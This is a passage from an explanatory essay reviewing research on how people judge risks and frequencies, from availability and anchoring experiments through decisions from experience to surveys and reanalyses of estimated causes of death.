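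The formula fitted better than either version of availability in every study. Among the Munich students, it scored 0.65 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.45 for availability based on speed and 0.35 for availability based on number. The formula also did better than a rule based on how often consonants in general, or vowels in general, begin words. In a final experiment, 77 students had to produce words before they judged the letters, which should have encouraged them to judge from what they had recalled. Their estimates for the first position rose slightly but the order of the letters stayed the same, so recall influenced their judgement a little without replacing what they already knew about the letters.

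Sedlmeier and colleagues attribute the original finding partly to the choice of letters. Of the 20 English consonants, 12 are more common in the first position than in the third, and Tversky and Kahneman used five of the other eight. In an earlier study by White, English speakers judged five consonants of each kind. They were right about all five that are more common in the first position and three of the five that are more common in the third.

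However, the choice of letters cannot be the whole explanation. Regression moves an estimate towards 50% but not past it, so with regression alone people would still have said that K and L are more common in third position. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's participants said the opposite, and that result has been replicated. In *Many Labs 3*, Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated a set of psychological experiments with students at 20 institutions in the United States and Canada and with an online sample. According to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, about 2,900 participants answered the letter question, and on average they judged the letters to be more common in first position.

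Both findings can be true. English speakers misjudge some letters in the direction that availability predicts, while people's judgements across a wider range of letters follow the real frequencies fairly well. Gigerenzer and his colleagues have used results like these in their wider dispute with Kahneman and Tversky over how often human judgement goes wrong. The German studies are good evidence against two specific versions of the heuristic, but they did not directly repeat the original, because they tested a different language and pair of positions.

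### Experiments with starting numbers

Anchoring also affects estimates, but here the experimenter supplies a number instead of relying on what people remember. Tversky and Kahneman came close to the idea in 1973, when they gave two groups five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending series and 512 for the ascending one, and the correct answer is 40,320. They suggested that people multiply the first few numbers and extrapolate. The first three numbers of the descending series multiply to 336, while the first four of the ascending series multiply to only 24.

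They presented this as a case of anchoring in a 1974 article in *Science*, which added an experiment with a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

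Anchoring has been much easier to reproduce than the effect of listing 12 examples. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States. To test anchoring, they used four questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born in the United States each day. Participants received a number that was clearly too high or too low before estimating each answer. Anchoring was one of the ten effects that replicated consistently.

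Researchers can disagree about why anchoring works. Jacowitz and Kahneman's participants first said whether the true figure was above or below the anchor, then gave their estimate. Klein and colleagues dropped the first step and presented the anchor as information before asking for the estimate. A person who knows little about Chicago could sensibly take such information as a hint, as the Oregon students may have done with their starting figures. The wheel of fortune experiment is stronger evidence of error, because a number from a wheel gives no information about the United Nations.

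### One's own life as a starting point

A person's own case, unlike a random number, is evidence about the population, so the wheel experiment does not show that people go wrong in the same way when they start from their own lives. Suppose a smoker has no idea how common smoking is and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. Before taking their own habit into account, their best estimate is 50%. If they then count themselves as one person drawn at random from the population, it rises to 67%. A non-smoker who reasons in the same way arrives at 33%, and neither person has made a mistake.

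People who use their own case in an estimate make an error only if they give it too much weight given what else they know. Someone who already knows the habits of a hundred other randomly chosen people should change their estimate by less than one percentage point after counting themselves. To find an error, researchers therefore need to know what other information people had, and the experiments with starting numbers do not measure this.

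The multiplication task is a closer parallel than the wheel because nobody gave the participants a false starting point. They worked out the first steps correctly, ran out of time, and did not go far enough beyond their partial answer. A person who thinks of three friends and then generalises to the whole country may be doing something similar. But this is an analogy, and it would be hard to test because researchers cannot randomly assign people to be smokers. They could ask some smokers to think about their own smoking before estimating how common smoking is, and others to do so afterwards. A difference between the groups would still have two explanations, because thinking about one's own smoking also brings other smokers to mind.

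### From word lists to real risks

The experiments on names and letters are good evidence that what people can recall affects how common they think something is. The researchers controlled which names were famous and could compare groups who differed in little else. To detect the effect, they had to choose cases in which the most memorable category was not the largest, because otherwise people who judge from memory and people who know the answer would say the same thing.

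For the same reason, the proportion of wrong answers in these experiments cannot measure how often people are wrong elsewhere. Someone who always answers "first position" will be wrong about all five of Tversky and Kahneman's letters, right about half of White's ten, and right about 12 of the 20 English consonants. If the recorded lists had contained 20 famous names and 19 less famous ones, the 80 listeners who answered incorrectly would probably have been right.

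Memory misleads people about causes of death more often when the memorable causes are not the common ones. For suicide and homicide, whether memory misleads depends on where the memories come from, since the Oregon students' acquaintances and their newspaper suggested opposite answers. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher's list is the only source, and listeners hear it a few minutes before they answer.

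Tversky and Kahneman also applied their idea outside the laboratory, but without data. They imagined a clinician whose patient says he is tired of life. Patients who have attempted suicide are easy to remember, and the clinician may notice that nearly all of them were severely depressed and conclude that this depressed patient is likely to attempt it too. That would be a mistake, because most depressed patients never attempt suicide. Researchers would have to record real clinicians' predictions and follow their patients to learn how often clinicians reason this way and how often it leads them to the wrong answer.

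## Experiments in which people learn risks from their own sampling

The people who heard recorded lists of famous names could not choose what they heard, but outside the laboratory people usually collect their own cases. They do so a few at a time and stop when they feel they know enough, much as Simon's chooser stops at an option that is good enough. Psychologists imitate this with gambles whose odds participants have to discover for themselves. They call these choices "decisions from experience" and choices between options with stated odds "decisions from description."

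*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared choices based on stated odds with choices based on sampling, using 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read the possible pay-offs and their odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons, one for each option, and each click showed a random pay-off from that option. They could click as often as they liked, without winning or losing anything, before choosing one option to play for real money at two cents a point. There were six problems, and 25 students from each group answered each one.

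| Option A | Option B | Chose A after reading the odds | Chose A after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 for sure | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

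In all six problems, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did to those who had read the odds. In the first problem, the rare outcome was a 20% chance of winning nothing, and the students who sampled were much more likely to gamble. In the second, the rare outcome was a large prize, and they were less likely to gamble. The two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and only the difference in the fifth problem was small enough that it could be due to chance.

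This was surprising because prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose between gambles, predicts that people treat small probabilities as if they were larger than they are. Psychologists call this overweighting, and the opposite pattern underweighting. Both terms describe choices, not beliefs, so a student who takes the first gamble may know that it sometimes pays nothing.

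### How small samples miss rare events

The median student clicked 15 times per problem, or about seven times on each button. Samples this small often miss rare events altogether. If an event has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring on each draw, about 82% of people who draw 20 times will never see it (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). About 17% will see it once, which makes it look like a 5% risk, and the remaining 1 or 2% will see it more often.

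The 100 samples still average 1%, which is the true risk. But the risk looks like zero in most people's samples and at least five times too large in a few. Most people would therefore underestimate the risk even if they all reasoned faultlessly from what they saw. A person would need 69 draws for an even chance of seeing the event at least once, and 299 for a 95% chance.

The students' choices reflected what they had seen while sampling. In the problem with a 10% chance of 32 points, 18 of the 25 students who sampled never saw the 32. Including them, 19 students saw it less often than its odds implied. Only one of those 19 chose that option, compared with four of the other six.

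However, their samples were more lopsided than chance would normally make them. In the two problems with a 20% chance of getting nothing, 49 of 50 students saw this outcome less often than expected, when chance alone should have led to this for at most about two thirds of them. How the students decided when to stop sampling may have contributed. Whatever the reason, the study probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of choice.

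*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 datasets in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices after sampling. Another 2,200 people made about 31,000 choices from stated odds. The two groups' choices differed by an average of 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. The difference was about 20 points when one option was certain and about 7 when both were risky.

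The median number of draws was 20, split between two options. Someone who draws ten times from each will miss a 1-in-100 event about 90% of the time. In 36% of the choices, people had never seen at least one of the possible outcomes. People drew more often when more was at stake, and in one experiment that raised the pay tenfold, the typical number of draws rose from 11 to 33. They also drew more often when they could lose money. In two experiments, people made to feel fearful drew more often than people in a happy mood (45 times against 28 in one, and 45 against 6 in the other), so fearful people may end up with better evidence.

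People who sampled also made sensible use of what they found. Wulff and colleagues found that people who sampled chose the option with the higher average in their own sample a median of 66% of the time when they had seen every possible outcome, and 89% when they had not. People who read the odds chose the option with the higher expected value 55% of the time. The comparison favors the people who sampled, because small samples exaggerate the difference between options and so make the choice easier. But it suggests that their mistakes came mostly from their samples rather than from how they used them.

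### Whether recent draws count for more

Hertwig and colleagues proposed a second cause, that people give more weight to their most recent draws. They divided each student's draws into an earlier and a later half and used the averages in each half to predict the choice. The earlier half predicted 59% of choices correctly and the later half 75%. If recent draws count for more, someone with a large sample can still neglect a rare event, because it is unlikely to be among the last few draws. A person who drew 100 times but relied on the last five would have a 95% chance of overlooking a 1-in-100 event.

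Later studies disagreed about whether recent draws predict choices better than early ones. Of the 21 data sets that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten showed an advantage for recent draws, two showed an advantage for early draws and nine showed neither. Their own analysis found that recent draws predicted choices better when participants decided when to stop sampling, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws.

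Fading memory is a poor explanation for why recent draws predict choices, since it should matter most when people have to sit through a long series. A better explanation may be that people stop sampling once they have decided based on the latest draws. For example, suppose a woman sees nine zeros and then a 32, stops, and chooses that option. Her last draw predicts her choice even if she gave all ten draws equal weight. Wulff and colleagues point out that stopping like this cannot by itself cause people to underweight rare events. The evidence that small samples cause underweighting is therefore much stronger than the evidence that recent draws do.

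### What remains when the sample is accurate

Small samples do not fully explain the gap either. Wulff and colleagues looked only at choices where a person's sample came within a tenth of the true odds, and the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data to examine. Other experimenters have required people to draw 100 times or arranged for samples to match the stated odds. The remaining gap averaged about 15 points but ranged from 4 to 26, and some of these methods changed how people searched.

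Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, distinguish what people fail to see from how they treat what they do see. They cite two analyses from 2016 that compared people's choices with the frequencies they had experienced. In both, people overweighted the rare outcomes they had seen, and did so more after sampling than after reading the odds. The same person may therefore ignore a rare event that never occurred in their sample and overweight one that did. But of the 32 analyses Wulff and colleagues counted, 14 found overweighting after sampling and 12 found underweighting.

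Tiede and colleagues then ran two experiments in which people chose between an option they had read about and one they had sampled, like a patient choosing between a new medicine described in a leaflet and a familiar one. People treated the odds of both options in the same way and did not favour either.

*The Experience-Experience Gap* (2025) suggests that the set-up of a task matters more than learning from experience in itself. In one of its two tasks, participants preferred treasure chests with a small chance of a large prize, as people usually do when they read the odds. In the other, where participants were less able to learn the full range of pay-offs, this preference disappeared or reversed. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

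The newest explanation also relies on small samples, but ones recalled from memory. In a September 2026 talk at the Technion, *Explaining Variation in the Description-Experience Gap*, Heilprin proposed that people recall a few outcomes from each option and choose the option whose recalled outcomes are better. Suppose someone is choosing between 3 points for sure and a 10% chance of 32. If she recalls five draws of the gamble, there is a 59% chance that none of them is a 32, however many draws she has seen. When both options are risky, the same process can make people seem to underweight rare outcomes, overweight them or do neither. The model's predictions matched the direction of the gap in two preregistered experiments with 674 participants and in a reanalysis of 29 earlier studies. If the model is right, a doctor with thirty years of practice may judge a treatment from the few patients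 who come to mind.

### The hot stove effect

The students in Haifa risked nothing by clicking a button, so they had no reason to avoid an option that had just produced a bad result. In life, people learn about many risks only by taking them. Someone who avoids an option after a bad outcome stops collecting the evidence that could correct the impression. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call this problem the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat that sits on a hot stove-lid and will never sit on one again, not even a cold one.

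*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter, illustrates the bias with restaurants. Suppose half of a restaurant's meals are good and 1,000 people eat there once. The 500 who had a good meal go back, and half of them have a bad meal the second time. The other 500 never return. So 500 people have had no good meals, 250 have had one out of two, and 250 have had two out of two. Judging by their own meals, they estimate on average that 37.5% of the restaurant's meals are good. If everyone had gone back, the average would have been 50%.

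People who overrate the restaurant return and discover their mistake, while those who underrate it do not. Similarly, Simon's house seller could discover that his price was too high but not that it was too low. Avoiding the restaurant is still reasonable if there are others nearby, because a false belief about one restaurant does little harm. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) extended the theory to people who still choose a disliked option, only less often, so the bias does not require complete avoidance.

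*Hot Stove Effect*, a web page summarising this research, cites a 2016 study by Dittmar and Duchin, which found that managers who had worked for firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. This fits the theory, but a manager who has lived through a bankruptcy may also have learned accurately how easily firms fail.

When a danger is rare, the hot stove effect and small samples bias people in opposite directions. Of 100 people who each take a 1-in-100 risk 20 times, about 82 are unharmed and may conclude that there is no danger. The other 18 may stop taking the risk and remain too cautious because they get no more experience of it. The 82 carry on, and more of them are harmed over time. A group can therefore begin by taking the risk too lightly and end with many members who fear it too much. The web page reports a matching result from experiments,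 in which people take fewer risks as they gain experience.

Caution after a bad outcome wears off if people cannot avoid the activity. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Dynamic Response to Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2022) cites a study in which drivers were less likely to speed in the two months after a severe collision. The safe journeys that followed gave them evidence that people who avoid an activity never get.

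### From gambles to real hazards

Hertwig and Wulff use the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella to show how a parent and a doctor can see the same risk differently. The vaccine causes a seizure with fever in 2 to 16 of every 10,000 children. At the lower rate, a doctor would have to give 23,024 doses to have a 99% chance of seeing one such seizure. Most doctors who judged only from their own patients would consider the risk practically zero, while a parent who reads about seizures on a website critical of vaccines may give it far too much weight. The website would probably also leave out that measles kills an estimated 9 to 28 of every 10,000 unvaccinated people exposed to it.

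News reports and friends' stories can have the same effect as that website, because they describe the cases in which something happened and rarely mention the others. Personal experience includes the uneventful days, but it usually covers too few days to include a rare event. So people may overestimate a rare risk after hearing about vivid cases, or dismiss it after uneventful experience, as when they let flood insurance lapse after some dry years. Which error a person makes depends partly on their sources of information and partly on luck.

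In a 2008 experiment by Barron, Leider and Stack, a warning influenced people more at the start of a series of choices than after they had been making choices without harm for a while. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that this effect may be one reason nearly 800,000 people live in the zone most threatened by Vesuvius, despite volcanologists' warnings and cash offers to move.

The volcano last erupted in 1944. If, for illustration, the chance of an eruption were 1% a year, 82 quiet years in a row would still happen about 44% of the time, so residents who feel reassured by the quiet are relying on weak evidence. In the gambles, the odds stay fixed and each draw is independent, so longer samples are more accurate on average, but a volcano may become more dangerous the longer it is quiet.

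The gambling experiments are good evidence that small samples lead people to neglect rare events, because researchers know the true odds and everything each participant saw. They are weaker evidence about how much this matters for real hazards. Participants stand to lose only a few cents and start out knowing nothing about the odds, whereas residents near Vesuvius have heard of Pompeii. The experiments also record choices and seldom ask people how common they think the rare event is. When researchers have asked, people's estimates of what they had seen were reasonably accurate on average. Residents near Vesuvius may likewise have a fair idea of the risk and stay for a job, a house or family.

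## Surveys of how many people die from different causes

Researchers have a record of the draws in a gambling experiment, but not of the deaths a person has heard about. They can still ask people how many die of each cause and compare the answers with official figures. The most influential of these surveys is the Oregon study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, which produced the finding about suicide and homicide.

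The researchers chose 41 causes of death, ranging in frequency from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to all diseases together, which killed about 1.7 million people a year. They left out obscure causes and those whose death tolls varied greatly from year to year.

### Which of two causes kills more people

The researchers showed students and League of Women Voters members 106 pairs of causes of death. The more common cause in each pair was between 1.25 and about 100,000 times as frequent as the other. The students picked the more common cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Both groups were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, and often wrong when the difference was smaller.

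They were much worse at estimating how large the difference was. Car accidents killed about 1.4 times as many people as diabetes (27 against 19 per 100,000 residents a year). Nearly everyone knew that car accidents killed more, but the average student thought they killed 356 times as many, and the average League member 100 times. These averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few enormous answers.

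Participants sometimes misjudged which of two causes killed more people. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students thought strokes killed more, and on average the students judged accidents to be 25 times as deadly. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but most students thought tornadoes killed more. The typical student's ratios were wrong by a factor of 22.5, and the typical League member's by a factor of 17.6.

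The answers were consistent, however. On average, the students judged accidents 26.3 times as deadly as strokes, and strokes 10.5 times as deadly as emphysema, which implies that accidents are 276 times as deadly as emphysema. When they compared accidents with emphysema directly, they said 269. Separate guesses about each pair would not agree so closely, so the students seem to have had a stable sense of how common each cause was, though it was wrong in places.

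People were also too confident in their judgments. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a follow-up in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, and when they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. Almost a third of the participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, which was wrong.

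### How many people each cause kills

A wrong ratio does not show which of the two causes a person has misjudged, so the researchers asked 74 other students to estimate the yearly deaths from each cause. Each student started from one of two true figures, either 50,000 deaths from car accidents or 1,000 from electrocution.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate, starting from 50,000 car deaths | Average estimate, starting from 1,000 electrocutions |
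|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 91,285 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The estimated death tolls varied less from cause to cause than the actual ones. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students who started from a figure of 50,000 deaths estimated that it killed only 68 times as many. The researchers called the tendency to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones the primary bias. Students who started from 50,000 tended to overestimate causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimate those that killed more. In the other group, the dividing point was around 250.

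The table also shows that one group's estimate for accidents was eight times its estimate for strokes, and the other group's was 19 times, although strokes killed more people. The researchers called the tendency to judge some causes as more frequent than other, equally frequent causes the secondary bias. To measure it, they drew a curve through all of a group's estimates and calculated how far each cause lay from the curve. On the first group's curve, a cause as common as diabetes would have an estimate of about 6,300 deaths, but the group's estimate for diabetes was 2,138.

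The two groups' departures from their curves had a correlation of 0.91. So the starting number raised or lowered the estimates overall but had little effect on which causes people overestimated or underestimated relative to their group's curve.

Many later accounts say that people overestimate dramatic deaths, but don't say what the estimates are being compared with. The first group's average estimate for homicide was less than half the true figure. It was an overestimate only relative to the curve, at about twice the curve's value.

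### Possible explanations of the primary bias

A dislike of writing very large numbers presumably does not explain why people underestimate large ratios between causes of death. To test this explanation, the Oregon researchers gave similar tasks to students who compared the frequencies of English words, such as "the" and "cork", and to others who compared the numbers of people in various occupations. The students who compared words did not underestimate large ratios at all, and those who compared occupations did so only when the true ratio was around 1,000.

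The researchers suggested two explanations instead. People might anchor on some typical number of deaths and adjust it too little for each cause. They might also use the availability heuristic, judging how common a cause is by the cases they recall. In a 1966 experiment, Cohen found that people who remembered any words from a category remembered about as many from large categories as from small ones. If people also recall roughly as many heart attacks as drownings, and judge from what they recall, their estimates will be too similar.

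Regression toward the mean, which narrowed the range of estimates for letter frequencies, could produce the same pattern here even if people don't think about death in any special way. Heart disease is near the top of the true ranking, so errors are much more likely to move it down than up. Botulism is near the bottom, so errors mostly move it up.

A person might also narrow the range for good reason. Someone with only a vague impression of how many people die of asthma should give it limited weight and move the estimate towards the typical figure for causes of death. Statisticians call this shrinkage towards a category average. It improves accuracy on average because vague impressions are more often too extreme than too moderate.

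The right amount of shrinkage depends on how closely a person's impressions match the true figures. On a scale where each step is a tenfold increase in deaths, the best slope for the estimates is the square of their correlation with the true figures. In the group that started from 50,000, the typical student's correlation was 0.66, so the best slope was about 0.44. The slope of the group's average estimates was about 0.43, so a cause that killed ten times as many people received an estimate about 2.7 times as high. In the group that started from 1,000, the best slope was about 0.59 and the actual slope was about 0.53.

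This calculation is rough because it combines a typical individual's correlation with a group's average estimates. But it suggests that the students narrowed the range by about as much as they should have, given how little they knew. It does not show that they did so by accounting for their own ignorance, because they could have produced the same slope by starting from a typical number and adjusting too little, or by recalling about the same number of deaths from every cause.

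### Whether people know the risks of their own age group

According to *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects* (Armantier, 2006), the economists Daniel Benjamin and William Dougan proposed in 1997 that the students may have known the death rates of their own age group well and those of the whole country badly. People have most reason to learn about the risks they face themselves, and road accidents matter much more to a 20-year-old than heart disease or stroke.

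If this is right, a student who estimates national deaths from the deaths of other young people will make errors that look like bias. The Oregon researchers had made a similar point about the secondary bias. Their students had probably known few people who had died of stroke, stomach cancer or diabetes, and rated all three too low relative to the curve. However, the League members made almost the same errors as the students in the paired comparisons, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two groups' departures from the expected ratios. If the League members were older than the students, as seems likely, age cannot account for much of the secondary bias.

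Benjamin, Dougan and Buschena (2001), in *Individuals' Estimates of the Risks of Death*, tested the idea with a new survey and found no evidence that people underestimate common risks. People did slightly overestimate the rarest ones, but the researchers attributed this to truncation. Nobody can estimate fewer than zero deaths, so errors about a cause that kills two people a year will mostly be overestimates.

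Their participants had answered questions about the whole population and then about their own age group. Armantier suspected that the first set had influenced the second. He recruited 210 students at Stony Brook in New York State, divided them into six groups of 35, and offered $50 to the most accurate person in each. Three groups each answered only one set of questions, about either the whole country, their own age group or people aged 40 to 44. All three showed the usual primary bias, and the students were no more accurate about their own age group than about people twice their age.

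Students estimated deaths in their own age group much more accurately after first estimating national deaths. The slope relating their estimates to the true figures rose from 0.20 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Armantier's explanation was that they started from their large national estimates and reduced them too little, which happened to offset their usual underestimation of common causes.

He tested this by asking another group about the whole country and then about people aged 40 to 44. Their answers about the older group were also nearly unbiased, though they had no special reason to know its death rates. This is strong evidence that the accurate answers came from the order of the questions rather than from people's knowledge of their own age group.

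Armantier found some support for the argument. Students agreed with one another somewhat more about causes of death in their own age group than in the country as a whole, and ranked those for their age group slightly more accurately. *YOLO*, a paper on household finance by Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, instead links age to errors in beliefs about death. Young people overestimated their chance of dying soon, and older people overestimated their chance of living a long time. The researchers attribute this to people giving too much weight to the causes of death that are most salient at their age.

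### Newspapers and the secondary bias

Lichtenstein and colleagues thought the news partly caused the secondary bias. They read the local daily paper for every other month of 1975, 184 days in all, and found no reports of deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis. Tornadoes were the eighth most reported cause. The paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, and gave homicides 5,043 square inches of text, compared with 357 for suicides.

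They then compared the counts with the students' estimates. The number of deaths in the newspaper had correlations of 0.59 and 0.56 with the two groups' departures from the curve, while the number among people the raters had known had a correlation of only 0.19 in both groups. The estimates themselves correlated much more strongly with deaths among acquaintances (0.90 and 0.88) than with deaths in the newspaper (0.56 and 0.54). On these figures, the overall order of the estimates resembled the pattern of deaths young people see among those they know, while the departures from the curve resembled the pattern in the news.

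The students also tended to overestimate causes that kill many people at once. People rated seven of the 41 causes as clearly taking more than one life in a typical fatal event. Six of those seven, including floods, tornadoes and fires, were among the ten causes that the students most overestimated relative to the curve. Newspapers report such events heavily, so it is hard to tell whether the students were responding to the coverage or to the events.

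In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, two members of the Oregon team, extended the newspaper counts to two papers on opposite coasts of the United States. According to a summary by Slovic and colleagues, diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers published more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but there were about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long.

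After Combs and Slovic allowed for how common each cause of death really was, the number of deaths reported in the papers correlated with people's estimates at 0.89 and 0.85. These strong correlations may mean that newspapers shape beliefs, but Slovic and colleagues warned that the influence could run the other way, because editors print what readers already think important. Editors and readers may also pay more attention to violent deaths for the same reasons, without either influencing the other.

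The Oregon researchers then tried to remove the bias by explaining it. They gave 52 new students 31 of the original pairs, including 21 that earlier participants had badly misjudged. They told 30 of the students that people judge by what they can easily imagine or remember and by what the media publicise, and asked them not to let this bias their answers. The other 22 received no explanation. The explanation made no difference. The students who heard it were the most accurate group on 10 pairs, the students who didn't hear it on 12, and the participants in the first experiment on the remaining nine.

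In another attempt, the researchers picked 19 badly misjudged pairs, showed students earlier participants' average answer to each and asked them to improve on it. Students who also heard about the likely sources of error did better than the earlier average 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who did not.

These failures are understandable, because the researchers asked people to correct for a distortion without giving them the information they needed to do it. A student who knows that newspapers exaggerate some causes of death still does not know by how much, or what the true figures are. The students' errors also may not have come from the news.

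### Looking again at dramatic deaths

Textbooks often cite the Oregon study as proof that the news distorts people's sense of risk. Pachur pointed out in 2024 that the researchers had never tested statistically whether people overestimate dramatic causes more than undramatic ones. He set out to run that test and to see whether the pattern appeared in other data.

Pachur's search turned up 816 articles. He wanted studies that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage for at least 20 of the 41 causes, and only two besides the original qualified. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) had asked 45 people about deaths in Germany, and Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) had asked 85 people about deaths in Switzerland. Pachur used each study's own measure of coverage, which was the Oregon students' ratings of how often they heard about each cause in the media for the original study,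 the number of mentions in newspapers for the German one, and the number of cases that participants could recall from the media for the Swiss one.

Pachur used remarks in the original papers to sort the causes into 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic ones. Suicide and deaths from pregnancy fitted neither group. This sorting favoured the original finding, because the papers had called some causes "sensational" or "quiet killers" after noting that the students had over- or underestimated them. He therefore also asked 250 Americans to rate how dramatic each cause was, and repeated every analysis with their ratings.

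He then compared rankings instead of numbers. A cause's relative rank is the share of the other causes that are less common:

relative rank = (rank from the bottom − 1) / (number of causes − 1)

Homicide was the 13th most common of the 41 causes, so its relative rank was 28/40, or 0.70. The Oregon students' estimates placed it eighth, a relative rank of 0.825. The difference, 0.125, measures how much they overrated it relative to the other causes. Pachur calculated the difference between each cause's rank in the media and its true rank in the same way.

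Pachur used Bayes factors to decide whether drama made a difference. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. A value of 10 favours an effect by ten to one, and a value of 0.1 favours no effect by the same margin. He treated values between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

The media overrepresented dramatic causes of death in all three countries. Relative to their true ranks in a list of 41 causes, dramatic causes ranked about ten places higher in the media than undramatic ones across the three studies. The Bayes factors for the American and Swiss data ranged from about 750 to 28,000. The German evidence was weaker, with a Bayes factor of 62 using the drama ratings and an inconclusive 1.9 using the two categories.

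People's estimates showed this pattern only in the Oregon data, where Bayes factors of 8.2 and 6.2 gave moderate evidence for it. In the German and Swiss data, the Bayes factors were between 0.07 and 0.22, so the answers were about 5 to 15 times more likely if drama made no difference than if it did. Across the three studies, people ranked dramatic causes only about one place too high compared with undramatic ones, with a plausible range from one place too low to almost four places too high.

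Newer counts also show that the media are skewed, though not always in the same direction. In *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, Gardiner and Allan describe a study in which homicide and terrorism received more coverage than chronic diseases, which cause 70% of American deaths. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compared deaths in films with the official figures for 2021 and found that films strongly over-represent suicide. Someone who learned about causes of death from films might therefore be less likely to make the Oregon students' mistake.

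### Acquaintances or the news

All three studies had also collected information about deaths among people the participants knew. Pachur found that, after allowing for how common each cause really was, these deaths predicted people's estimates better than media coverage did in all three studies. The Bayes factor for a link between estimates and deaths among acquaintances was about 120. For a link between estimates and media coverage it was 0.17, which is moderate evidence against one. Media coverage predicted estimates only in the Oregon data.

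Pachur concluded that people notice where their examples come from, and said in a statement from the Technical University of Munich (2024) that "we are not helpless in the face of distortions in reporting". People can recall plenty of murders from the news, but may discount them because they know the news is a poor sample, and rely on the people they know instead. This would be a more discerning process than the availability heuristic as Tversky and Kahneman described it. It would also be sensible, since deaths among acquaintances matched the true ranking of causes more closely than media coverage did in all three studies.

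The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that estimates do not follow the news. Pachur observed that people's estimates resemble the deaths among their acquaintances, but the resemblance could have another cause. A young person's acquaintances are mostly young and local, so they die mostly of what kills young people nearby. A student who had learned about those risks from parents, teachers or a doctor would give estimates that matched the acquaintances' deaths without thinking of any of them.

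The news may still affect other estimates, even if it is only weakly linked to estimates of death rates. In *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (2026), a survey about the size of racial minorities, white Americans' estimates for their own neighbourhood were most closely linked to their social circle, while those for the country were most closely linked to how often they saw news about people of colour. The surveys of deaths asked about whole countries, where one might have expected the news to matter most.

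Pachur had co-written both studies that disagreed with the Oregon data, so other teams' findings matter. He identified eight more data sets with estimates but no measure of coverage. The largest, from *Dead Reckoning* (Hakes and Viscusi, 2003), had 462 participants and included 23 of the causes, and the smallest had 17 participants. He ran two tests on each data set, one using the categories and one using the drama ratings. Ten of the 16 tests gave moderate evidence that drama made no difference, and the other six were inconclusive.

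The result was also inconclusive when he combined all 11 data sets, with Bayes factors of 0.40 for the categories and 0.67 for the ratings, both leaning slightly towards no effect. Yet people placed causes a little too high when others had rated them as more dramatic, and the plausible range for this effect excluded zero. Any general tendency to overestimate dramatic deaths is therefore probably small and much weaker than the distortion in the news. The textbook claim that the public's errors match that distortion goes well beyond these data.

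Pachur's method also cannot detect the primary bias, because it uses rankings. Someone who estimates 379 deaths from botulism and 25,900 from heart disease still has them in the right order. His title refers to "unbiased minds", but the people he studied could be wrong about heart disease by a factor of 28 without affecting his results. He acknowledged that ranks are a coarse measure, but argued that they had been fine enough to detect the pattern in the Oregon data.

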